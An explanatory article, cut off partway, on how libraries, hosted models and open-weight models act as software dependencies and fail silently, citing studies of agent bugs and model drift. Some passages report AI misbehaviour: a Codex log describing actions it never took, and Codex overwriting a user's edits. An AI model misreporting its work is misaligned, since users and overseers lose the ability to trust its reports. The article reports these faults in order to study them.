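# How outside code and trained models change the way software fails

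## Programs built from outside code and trained models

Few software products contain only code that their makers wrote. A team that builds a booking system for a clinic writes part of it and takes the rest from elsewhere, such as a library that handles dates, a database, and a service that sends text messages. Teams now often also use artificial intelligence (AI) models, which they rent over the network or download. Each outside part saves work, but it can also break, change, disappear, or carry an attacker's code into the product. The product then fails even if the team's own code has no faults.

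A product's base codebase is the code that its own team writes, reviews and can change. Any outside part that the product needs in order to work is a dependency. Russ Cox's *Our Software Dependency Problem* (2019) defines the term only for code, but a model or a remote service is a dependency in the same sense.

Programmers share code in packages, or libraries, and publish them in public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A tool called a package manager downloads a package together with every other package it needs. The packages a team requests by name are its direct dependencies, and the others are indirect. Cox observes that many developers have never looked at the full list. His example is an eight-line npm package that prepares text for use in a search pattern. In January 2019, almost a thousand other packages listed it as a direct dependency, but 30% of the 750,000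 packages on npm depended on it indirectly.

A trained component gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. To teach a model to recognise complaints in letters, for example, a training program runs many letters through it and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until the outputs are right often enough. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats such models as a new class of dependency because learned parameters, rather than explicit source code, determine what they do.

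A team can use a hosted model or an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and the team reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another and gets answers back. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, one benefit of downloading a model is that its provider cannot change or withdraw it once it is in use. An organisation that builds either kind of model into its own product is called the deployer.

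In some products, called AI agents, the model's output selects actions such as opening a file or sending a message. Plugins connect the agent to the services that carry out those actions. A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads and follows. A skill for water damage might list the documents to request and include a script that adds up repair quotes.

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version, so that it changes only when the deployer decides. In pip, the usual installer for Python packages, a line such as `SomePackage == 1.2.3` pins a package. pip's documentation page *Repeatable Installs* explains that pinning protects a program from bugs and incompatibilities in new releases, and that the command `pip freeze` records the exact versions of indirect dependencies too. But a pinned version also keeps its flaws. Cox recounts that a repaired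 version of Apache Struts, a package for building websites, came out on 7 March 2017. Scans at the credit-reporting company Equifax missed some servers that still ran the old version, and attackers found those servers on 13 May.

### An insurance-claims assistant

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant for handling claims. A policyholder writes in about a burst pipe. The assistant sends the letter to a hosted model, which picks out the policy number, the date, the kind of damage and the sum claimed. The assistant then uses a downloaded model to search the insurer's policy documents and past claims. The model turns each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings, and the assistant looks for the lists nearest to the letter's. The hosted model drafts a recommendation from the results. A claims handler approves the larger payments, and a plugin sends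 the money through an outside payment service.

A gateway library sits between the program and the hosted model and puts requests into the form each provider expects. It holds the access keys, the secret strings that let the insurer use its accounts with those providers. Attackers have compromised LiteLLM, a real library of this kind. The insurer's own team wrote the upload page, the rules on cover and limits, the approval screen and the logs.

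| Part | Can the team read it? | Test it? | Freeze it? | Repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base codebase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted model | No | Only by sending inputs and checking the answers | Only if the provider offers a fixed version, and while it still serves it | No; the team can reword its requests or switch models |
| Downloaded search model | It can open the weights but not read behaviour off them | Yes, as often as it likes, on the same copy | Yes, by keeping the files | In part, by further training or replacement |
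| Gateway library | Yes, if the source code is public | Yes | Yes, by pinning it and its indirect dependencies | Yes, in its own copy, or by waiting for the maintainers |
| Payment plugin | The part on its own machines, at most | Yes, if the supplier offers a test account | The local part only | Rarely; it can cut the plugin's permissions |

The downloaded model is a file that the team has, and it will be the same next year. The team requests the hosted model by name, and the provider can change which model that name refers to.

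Many teams don't record information they could about the models they use. Yasmin and colleagues examined 401 open-source projects that rely on downloadable models for their core functions. Of these, 52.6% used several models, but only 12% specified a model's version and only 21.2% listed all their models anywhere outside the source code. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 projects and found model changes in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases, about a third as often as library changes. Developers mostly added models and left the old ones in place, sometimes adding a new model just to check an existing one. These findings don't prove that missing version numbers have done much damage so far. Yasmin and colleagues concede that developers seldom report versioning as a critical problem, and they suggest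 that the risk may be latent.

### Why teams reuse outside parts

Programmers use outside code mostly because they would do worse writing it themselves. The well-known packages contain code that took expertise to write and that other people have already debugged. SQLite, a small database found in a great many programs, has over 30,000 test cases by Cox's count, far more than an insurer would write for a database of its own. When thousands of programs call the same function, someone else has probably met a bug in it first, and the maintainers may already have fixed it.

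Reusing a trained model saves even more than reusing code, since training a big model from scratch takes computing power and skills that few companies have. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) attributes such savings to specialisation, because organisations that focus on one step get good at it. The paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to describe a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply one another with models, data, chips, money and staff. It adds that specialisation also creates chokepoints, where trouble at one supplier can spread to everyone who relies on it.

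Cox accepts code reuse but thinks there is now less reason to trust outside code. Companies once bought their outside software from known sellers, with a support agreement and some legal recourse. With free packages, they relied on reputation instead, which worked while packages were few and large. An eight-line package from a stranger offers neither those protections nor a reputation to rely on. Sometimes a good team does better writing its own code. When Cox and a colleague built a code-search service at Google, they planned to use PCRE, a popular package for matching text patterns. It had a history of security flaws, and in one basic test it ran 70 times slower than the fastest alternative. They eventually replaced all of it, piece by piece.

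The case for reusing a package is strong if the package is mature and heavily tested, but much weaker if it is obscure. The case for reusing a model is strong on cost but harder to judge on quality. A hosted model may have millions of users, but hardly any of them give it handwritten letters about burst pipes and check whether it read the policy number correctly.

### How far the dependencies reach

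In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) present LLMSCBench, a dataset they built to trace what AI applications depend on. They collected 3,859 applications, in 36 categories, from Hugging Face as it stood on 18 July 2025. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models, datasets and small applications.

Libraries were easier to trace than models. Python programmers list the packages they need in a requirements file, and the researchers traced each entry's dependencies until they reached packages that need no others. Only 2,008 of the applications listed the models they used. Starting from those models, the researchers followed records of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new examples. To identify datasets, they had a language model suggest names from the written descriptions, and people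 checked the suggestions.

| | Used directly | Added by tracing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2,975 | 106,236 | 109,211 |
| Datasets | 2,406 | 68 | 2,474 |
| Libraries | 6,089 | 2,773 | 8,862 |

The total of 109,211 models overstates how many the applications depend on, because it includes both the models from which a given model descends and the models that other people have since made from it. If a stranger fine-tunes the insurer's search model, the stranger's version is counted, though the claims assistant doesn't depend on it. Counting descendants also helps explain why 161 models account for 90.1% of the total, since the models with the most descendants add the most to it. Direct use was much more scattered, with 2,059 of the 2,975 models appearing in only one application each. A more reliable finding is that 42.8% of the models in direct use were fine-tuned from other models,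 so a deployer who picks one supplier often inherits the work of another.

Chains of libraries that depend on other libraries were most often seven levels deep, and the deepest had fifteen. About half the applications (49%) relied on at least one library with a publicly known security flaw, and roughly 70% of those applications could have installed fixed versions of some of the flawed libraries. A flaw in a library doesn't always expose the program that uses it, because the program may never call the faulty function. The sample also leans towards hobby projects, nearly two thirds of them with 50 "likes" or fewer, so an insurer should probably do better. But Ma and colleagues could count only what developers had declared, and may have missed some flaws. For libraries, they could look up 1,229 catalogued vulnerabilities in public databases. No such database existed for models, so they searched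 user discussions and manually confirmed 325 of 3,919 candidate reports.

The number of public models on Hugging Face keeps growing and was over 2.5 million in February 2026, according to Melina Beykou's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Companies don't seem to know much more about what is in their own products than the hobbyists do. The firm Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) surveyed 18 people from government and industry for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), and 78% reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. With so few respondents, the figure is only a hint.

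### Promises, changes and permissions

A team cannot inspect thousands of parts with equal care, but it can ask what each part's supplier promises, who can change the part, and what the part is allowed to do inside the product.

The gateway library's maintainers promise a list of functions and the form of their results, usually under a licence that disclaims any warranty. They can change the library, and so can anyone who steals their passwords or gets control of a package further down the dependency chain. The library's access is alarming because it reads every outgoing letter and holds the keys. Ordinary packages tend to have this much access by default. Cox notes that even in safer programming languages, code often has access to far more than it needs.

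The hosted model's provider promises a format, a price and perhaps a level of availability, but not that the date will be right. The provider alone decides when to change the model. By itself the model can only return text, so its power depends on what the insurer's program does with that text. The search model comes with hardly any promise, but nobody outside the team can alter the copy on the team's disk, and it can work without a network connection. The payment plugin, which moves money, probably has the firmest contract of the four.

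The gateway library, which a programmer may have added in an afternoon, can do more harm on its own than the hosted model, although people usually worry more about the model.

### Accident and attack, reliability and safety

Two cases from the npm registry show that an accident and an attack can look alike to the people affected. In March 2016 the developer of left-pad, a package with a single eight-line function, deleted it from the registry without intending to break anything. Most users of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser, could not build their programs, and many had never heard of left-pad. In November 2018 developers discovered that event-stream, a package for handling streams of data, contained disguised code that stole from large Bitcoin wallets belonging to users of the Copay app. Someone had added the code two and a half months earlier.

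Both failures came through a dependency that people trusted, but they call for different precautions. People noticed the deletion at once, while the theft depended on going unnoticed, and event-stream would presumably have passed a test of whether it handled streams correctly. An attacker also chooses the target. Beykou compares a shared package to a warehouse of standard bolts. If someone swaps the bolts for defective ones, every product built with them inherits the defect.

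Reliability and safety come apart in a similar way. In the glossary of Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a reliable AI system consistently performs its intended function under the conditions for which its makers designed it. A safe one is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malfunction or through malicious misuse. Cox's way of reckoning the cost of a bad dependency helps to separate the two. List the possible bad outcomes, multiply the cost *c* of each by its probability *p*, and add up:

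expected cost = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃ + …

Better reliability makes malfunctions less likely, but safety also depends on how much harm they do, which depends largely on the product around the part. Suppose the hosted model misreads the sum claimed in one letter out of a thousand, and the insurer receives 50,000 letters a year, which makes about 50 misreadings. If a claims handler sees each letter next to the extracted sum, most of the 50 take a minute to correct. But if the plugin pays whatever sum the same model returns, a single lost decimal point can turn a payment of £1,200.00 into one of £120,000.

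## Why a trained component has no firm contract with the code around it

To work out how long ago a pipe burst, the insurer's program passes two dates to a date library and gets back a number of days. The library's documentation states a precondition, which is what the caller must supply (two valid dates), and a postcondition, which is what the function then returns (the days between them). Programmers call the pair a contract. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that callers rely on such contracts without checking them again, and can do so because code fixes what the function does. Libraries have bugs and vague documentation too, but a programmer who gets the wrong number of days can point to the sentence in the documentation that the result contradicts, and the maintainers can correct the code.

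Nobody can write a firm contract for the hosted model that picks the sum claimed out of a policyholder's letter. The letter may mention the price of the bathroom, a plumber's deposit and last year's claim before getting to the sum, or may never state a sum at all. If the team had rules that found the right figure in every letter, it would have written a program and saved the fee. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that people need machine learning exactly where they cannot express the behaviour they want in software logic without relying on outside data. A supplier can offer an average, such as 999 letters out of 1,000 read correctly in a test. The insurer can use that to estimate how many mistakes to expect, provided its letters resemble the test letters, but not to tell whether the figure from a particular letter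 is right.

### Five problems that Google engineers described in 2015

Sculley and his co-authors at Google based their argument on years of running live systems rather than on measurements. "Technical debt" is programmers' slang for shortcuts that save time now and create more work later. They thought machine learning was especially prone to it, because data shapes what a system does and can undo the boundaries that programmers draw between its parts.

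Sculley and colleagues start with entanglement, which means that the weight a model learns for each input depends on all the others. A model that scores insurance claims for fraud might take in the sum claimed, the age of the policy, the postcode and the number of earlier claims. If the insurer starts recording sums without tax, retraining may also shift the weights on postcode and policy age, even though those inputs haven't changed. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to training settings and the choice of data too. Splitting the job among several models and combining their outputs only partly helps. Combinations often work well because the models make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining mistakes now coincide with the others'.

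Language models create entanglement where programmers don't expect it. In ordinary code, a programmer can rename `sum` to `amount_claimed` throughout without changing what the program does. But a program often requests a language model's reply as a set of named fields. The model writes text one small piece at a time, with each field's name before its value, so the name influences the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes a way to isolate this influence by rewording one field's name while keeping the number, order and types of the fields the same.

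A correction cascade begins when a team has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem. Suppose the fraud model works for houses and the insurer wants to use it for boats. The team trains a small model that adjusts the house score for boats, and later another that adjusts the boat score for fishing boats. Each added model has learned to correct the mistakes of the one below it, so improving the bottom model makes the corrections above it wrong. The system can eventually reach what the paper calls an improvement deadlock, where making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse. The paper suggests either teaching the original model to tell the cases apart or paying for a separate model. An insurer that rents the original usually can't retrain it, so it has to pay for a separate one.

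Undeclared consumers are people or programs that use a model's output without telling the team that runs it. For example, the marketing department might use fraud scores from the claims log to decide who gets a renewal discount. The claims team can't warn marketing about a change because it doesn't know marketing is reading the log. Access restrictions prevent this. Without them, according to the paper, engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is most convenient.

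The paper's fourth problem, unstable data dependencies, arises when a model takes input from a system that someone else may change at any time, even to improve it. Compilers can list the code a program depends on, but far fewer tools trace where its data comes from. The usual defence is to freeze a versioned copy of the input, like pinning a package, but the copy goes stale.

Finally, there is glue code, which carries data into and out of a general-purpose package. The paper estimates that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code. Glue code tends to become so dependent on one package's quirks that trying another is impractical. The paper suggests wrapping such packages in a common interface, as the insurer's gateway library does for hosted models, though no wrapper can make two models give the same answers.

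### A better fraud score and a worse product

Sculley and colleagues give one example of an unstable dependency in which an input was miscalibrated, meaning its numbers didn't match real frequencies, until somebody corrected it without announcing the change.

Suppose the insurer buys a fraud score *s* from a supplier and doesn't know that, at least for low-risk claims, *s* is twice the true risk *p*. When the team introduced automatic payment, it tried several cut-offs on past claims and settled on paying without review whenever *s* was below 0.20. Because *s* = 2*p*, the rule applied to claims with *p* < 0.10. Then the supplier finds its mistake and fixes it, so that *s* = *p*. The same rule now pays claims without review whenever *p* < 0.20.

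| True risk of fraud | Old score | Old result | Corrected score | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.08 | Paid | 0.04 | Paid |
| 9% | 0.18 | Paid | 0.09 | Paid |
| 14% | 0.28 | Reviewed | 0.14 | Paid |
| 19% | 0.38 | Reviewed | 0.19 | Paid |
| 25% | 0.50 | Reviewed | 0.25 | Reviewed |

The claims are ranked in the same order as before, and the score is more accurate. Any test the supplier runs will show either no change or an improvement. But suppose 3,000 claims a year have a true risk between 10% and 20%, averaging 15%, and each is for £2,000. About 450 of them are fraudulent, and the insurer now pays out £900,000 a year on those without anyone reviewing them. Claims handlers would have caught some of the 450, though not all.

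Changing 0.20 to 0.10 takes a minute once someone knows about the correction, but finding out is hard because none of the insurer's code has changed and the program raises no error. Sculley and colleagues warn that a threshold set by hand may stop being valid whenever the model behind it is updated, and they suggest learning thresholds from fresh data instead. They also argue that a prediction should not be passed around as a bare number, but should carry information about how to use it and about the model that produced it. If the score had come with a version label, the insurer's program could have stopped at a label it didn't recognise.

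Fault is hard to assign here because the supplier's fraud score works as it should and the insurer's rule does what its programmer wrote. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "integration failure" for cases like this one, where each part works by itself but the combination fails.

### How the faults show up

A decent date library raises an error when given 31 February, which stops the program. But if a model is asked to extract the sum from a letter that never states one, it may well return a plausible sum, and the program keeps running.

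Some of the easier faults to see are in the format of the reply. Programs usually request replies in JSON, a text format in which `{"sum": 1200}` gives a field and its value. A model may produce valid JSON but wrap it in the marks that set off code on a web page. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) counts such a reply as a failure because it breaks the requested format, though it acknowledges that many people would accept it. Shao and colleagues found that h2oGPT, a program for processing documents, sometimes received a reply in a different notation and failed to decode it. Even when the reply did decode, a field might be missing or a time might have the wrong format.

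A model can also refuse. It might decline to process the description of a violent burglary in a claim, and the program then receives an apology instead of a sum. The surrounding code determines what happens next, and Weng and colleagues found some of it careless. STORM, a program that researches and writes articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to reply "Yes." or "No." The code checks only whether the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model refuses or replies with a lowercase "no". Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check in which a model decides whether an action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the action.

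Errors also pass from one step to the next. Weng and colleagues traced 917 kinds of output from model calls in 40 popular open-source agents and found that 71% went only to the program or to other models, so no person saw them before they took effect. In STORM, one model's output fed the next in chains of up to 12 steps. If the claims assistant misreads the year of the burst pipe, the later steps work properly, but the assistant searches the wrong year's policy and the hosted model drafts a recommendation that correctly quotes a clause that doesn't apply.

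*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for counts of such faults. It starts from 32,373 user reports, filed up to April 2026, about Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Gemini CLI, and the agent-building toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. Filters left 3,037 well-discussed bug reports, which two researchers sorted by hand. In 255 of them (8.4%), the bug appeared only when the model gave a particular kind of reply and the code around it handled that reply badly.

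| What the model did | Bugs | Commonest result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | Silent error (54) |
| Gave a tool an unexpected value | 62 | Crash (19) or endless retrying (19) |
| Broke the format that the code expected | 49 | Crash (21) |
| Took a valid action that the code could not see through | 23 | Crash (13) |
| Described events or facts that were not so | 20 | Silent error (18) |
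| Returned nothing | 12 | Error message in place of a reply (5) |
| Filled up the text that it can take in at once | 11 | Crash (6) |
| Called a tool or setting that does not exist | 11 | Crash (6) |

Silent errors were the largest group by result, with 108 of the 255, compared with 71 crashes. In one silent error, Codex produced an account of starting a web server, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a request, but the user had never given it access to those tools and the log contained no such actions. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, because users don't report wrong answers they haven't noticed.

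The table also doesn't show how much the surrounding code matters. When a model passed an unexpected value to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI sent the error back to the model, which often retried and failed again (13 of 29). CrewAI mostly showed the user a raw programming error (5 of 7).

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,268 bug-related posts and pieces of code about agents, and found that crashes made up 60.6% of the bugs on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 47% of those on the code-hosting site GitHub. Incorrect output made up only about 15–17%. This doesn't rule out silent failures by the model, because the study counted everything that goes wrong in building an agent, including clashing library versions and bad settings, which are ordinary software faults that fail visibly. Only 3.6% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 0.5%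 of the GitHub bugs were failures to parse a model's reply. A team building a claims assistant should therefore expect to spend most of its debugging time on crashes, and to find the silent errors later, if at all.

The cause of a failure is also harder to find. In *LIDL*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) collected 146 integration defects from real projects and noted that error messages often point to the line that calls the model when the cause is in a badly worded instruction or a settings file. In one project, the agent searched the web when asked "what can you do?" The code that chose the search was fine, but nobody had written an instruction that let the agent describe itself.

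Without a firm contract, people also can't agree on whether to fix the model or the code around it. In Chen and colleagues' sample, users submitted or demanded a change to the surrounding code in 66% of cases. Developers changed that code in 24% of cases, blamed the model in 15%, and took part in the discussion without settling where the repair belonged in 46%. For example, when Codex overwrote a user's own edits to a file, the user proposed recording the file's version before each change. An OpenAI developer answered that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

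### Do output schemas restore the contract?

The big providers now enforce schemas, which are formal descriptions of the fields a reply must have and the type of each. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide promises that the model will always follow the schema supplied, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) uses the word "guarantee". OpenAI's guide lists exceptions, including refusals and replies cut off at the length limit. Even with these exceptions, schema enforcement provides a real postcondition and removes a whole class of crashes.

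The method behind it, constrained decoding, also shows where the guarantee stops. At each step, a language model assigns a probability *p*(*v*) to every token *v*, a token being a word or a piece of one. Constrained decoding rules out the tokens that would break the schema and rescales the rest:

*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / *Z* if the schema allows *v*, and 0 if it doesn't,

where *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If two tokens are both allowed, the ratio between their probabilities stays exactly as it was. A schema that requires a number will therefore stop the model from writing "about twelve hundred pounds", but it does nothing to make 1200 more likely than 120000.

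*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks each. Without constraints, four of the five produced replies that matched the schema only 78.6–92.9% of the time. With constraints, all five reached 100%. Constraints also corrected some answers. Two models had been writing prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and their accuracy on that task went from 0 to 1. But on a task that called for a web search and then an email, the smallest model kept leaving out the email, an omission the schema permitted. Another model made both calls and got full marks, although its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

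These tests used small models and few tasks, and bigger models make fewer such errors. Bigger models also make fewer formatting errors, so there are fewer for a schema to prevent. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of whether models call the right function with the right arguments. For the Llama and Mistral models, whose output format was already always valid, adding a schema changed accuracy by 0.0 points. For a Qwen model, it raised the rate of valid formatting by 15.5 points but the rate of correct calls by only 5.5.

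Schemas can even make a model's replies worse. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the schema modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which each support only part of the standard schema language. On large, deeply nested schemas, these modes could lower both accuracy and the share of valid replies. The paper suggests this is probably because an unconstrained model can skip a difficult field and get the rest right. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises a related concern that models with fewer than three billion weights may need to write out their reasoning, which a rigid format leaves no room for. Chavan's small models mostly became more accurate under constraints, so the harm probably depends on how much reasoning the task requires.

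Validators, which are checks a programmer writes for the reply, can go further than schemas. The insurer's program can confirm that the policy number exists, that the date falls within the period of cover and that the sum appears in the letter. The last check would catch a lost decimal point. Many programs lack such checks. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where agents call a model. They had a language model list what each call needed to guarantee, without showing it the code, and people reviewed the lists. The code checked something both before and after the call in 82% of these places, but met every listed requirement in only 5.3%. The checks mostly covered whether a reply could be read, and less often whether it made sense, for instance whether the model had chosen an available action.

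Other analysts might list fewer gaps, and most of those listed posed no security threat. The researchers triggered failures through 38 distinct weaknesses, and small code changes that enforced the missing rule stopped the original failure every time. The changes fully closed only 23 of the weaknesses, partly because some of the others required judging meaning, which simple code can't do.

The insurer would soon run into the same limit. If a letter mentions a £300 deposit and a £1,200 claim, both sums pass every check above, and choosing between them means reading the letter, which is the job the team gave the model. The team could have a second model check the first, but the second has no firm contract either. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that applies written conditions on both type and meaning to every model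 call. When the model fails a condition, the layer steers it towards meeting that condition. The paper describes the result as probabilistic.

Checks on single replies are weakest when a supplier changes something. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) includes a sample report on a switch between two versions of a model that sorts support tickets. The share of replies that fit the schema falls only from 99.8% to 99.1%, but agreement with the grading rules falls from 97.4% to 91.2%, and nine highest-priority tickets come out one level lower. The schema accepts either priority because both are valid values. Similarly, a fraud score of 0.14 passes any check on a single claim both before and after the supplier's correction. The correction is visible only across many claims, when the average score halves overnight.

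## Hosted models that change while their name stays the same

The claims assistant requests its hosted model by a name, such as `gpt-6-sol`. The provider can change the model's weights, or any of the many other components involved in serving it, without changing the name.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists many of the parts that can change, and the table below groups them into seven layers. Four of the table's examples come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *Changelog*, and the other three come from *Silent Updates*.

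| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the probability of each next token | DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` while upgrading the model behind it to version 2.5 |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits the numbers in the model take up | Together AI serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format; Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose |
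| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's text | OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality in ChatGPT more conversational in January 2026 |
| Safety filters | Block some inputs and outputs | Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have |
| Routing | Picks the model or server for each request | In 2025 ChatGPT began sending messages that showed acute distress to a different model |
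| Reasoning effort | Sets how long the model works on a problem before answering | OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT in January 2026 |
| Serving software | Prepares the input and picks each token of the output | OpenAI fixed an image-handling bug in two GPT-6 models in September 2026 |

A team that uses an API writes its own system prompt and can often choose the reasoning effort, so it avoids some of these changes. It usually can't control the precision, filters, routing or serving software.

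OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a fault in how its software encoded images for them. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If an insurer had tested GPT-6 Sol on 23 September with policyholders' photographs of handwritten letters, its results would have been out of date two days later, though its own code had not changed.

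A silent update is a change in a served model's behaviour that the provider doesn't disclose with a version and a date. The image fix wasn't silent, since OpenAI named the models and the day, but the change to GPT-5.2's thinking time was partly silent. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI meant to shorten two of the settings, Standard and Light, but by mistake it also shortened Extended, the setting for people who want more thorough answers. Those people got less thinking time than they had chosen until OpenAI restored the setting 25 days later, on 4 February. OpenAI presumably didn't know about the mistake for much of that time.

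### Aliases and snapshots

A hosted model's name can be an alias, which the provider can point at new versions, or a snapshot, which refers to one fixed version. OpenAI's `chat-latest`, for example, is an alias for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it in May 2026, updated it in June, August and October, and recommends other model names for production use. Google Cloud's *model versions* page describes aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model.

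With an alias, a small team gets improvements without doing anything, and its program keeps working when the provider retires an old version. But the model can change on any day. Abraham and Bucknall's clearest case is DeepSeek, a Chinese provider. The name `deepseek-chat` has worked continuously since May 2024, and over nineteen months it passed through ten documented releases, about one every two months. DeepSeek published notes on them, but a team that used the name and didn't follow the notes had no other warning.

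It isn't always obvious whether a model's name is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that points to the newest dated snapshot of that version, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. The name `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same form but is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its names with the 4.6 generation. A programmer who learned the old rule, that a name without a date is an alias, would get the new names wrong.

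A hosted model can change even if its name includes a date, though for a while developers assumed that a dated model would stay the same. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated 05-06. Product manager Logan Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the previous version, dated 03-25, now pointed to the new one, so developers didn't need to do anything. In a post also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the programmer Simon Willison objected to a name with a clear date in it suddenly leading to a new model.

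Developers described the consequences in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's forum. One had requested the 03-25 version and posted the returned usage record, in which the `model_version` field read 05-06. The prompt had taken 8,920 tokens and the whole exchange 17,112. The difference of 8,192 tokens was the output limit, and the developer concluded that the new model had used all of it on internal reasoning before it could answer. Another developer reported that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes.

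Other people in the thread pointed out that Google's documentation had always said preview models might change without notice, which the developer who started the thread had already conceded. But one participant noted that if Google had switched the old name off, programs that used it would have failed at once and their owners would have known why. Because Google redirected the name instead, a developer could spend hours working out why the program behaved differently.

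The many complaints that the new model was worse are weak evidence, because satisfied users seldom post in such threads. The record with the wrong version in it is stronger evidence. A reply in a later thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, is also stronger evidence, because it confirms that the 05-06 name was in turn redirected to `gemini-2.5-pro`.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT and its critics

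People have argued since 2023 about whether newer versions of a model are worse or just different. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test used 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt asked for code only, and they sent each reply straight to the site's automatic judge. The share of replies that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5.

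The paper spread widely as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the newer GPT-4 had added non-code text around its programs and that nobody had checked whether the programs were correct. The added text was mostly a line of three backquotes before and after the code, which makes a chat window display the code neatly. Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed such text for a revised version of the paper and found that GPT-4's success rate had risen from 52% to 70%. The June version had got 35 of 50 programs right, but the judge had accepted only five of them in their original form.

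Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which comes mostly from its long and costly initial training, from its behaviour, which a provider can change cheaply by fine-tuning. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. They also criticised a test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, because all 500 numbers in it were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version mostly answered "prime" and the June version mostly answered "composite".

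The revised paper includes composite numbers and still reports a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because they chose composites with no factor below 30, whereas most composites picked at random are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could probably identify composites with small factors and defaulted to "prime" for the rest.

The critics were right about capability, but a formatting change can still break a product. A person who asks for code and gets it between two lines of backquotes can read it easily, but a program that passes the reply to Python gets a syntax error every time, because backquotes aren't valid Python. The claims assistant would fail the same way if its program expected a bare `{"sum": 1200}` and a new version began wrapping it in backquotes. A programmer who knows the cause can remove the wrapper with a line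 or two of code. Until someone does, every letter fails, even if the new version reads letters better than the old one.

A schema would now prevent this particular failure, but it would not prevent changes in the values, and the 2023 study also found some evidence of those. In an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. To measure normal variation, the researchers also ran each version twice, and the answers differed by 2.8% for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so the change between versions was well beyond chance. Other results improved, and Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

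### August and September 2025: faults underneath a fixed name

The 2023 study compared two versions with separate dated names, so a team that had pinned the March snapshot would have seen no change while OpenAI kept serving it. Pinning does not protect against changes in layers other than the model weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the software that serves its Claude models, none of which changed the weights.

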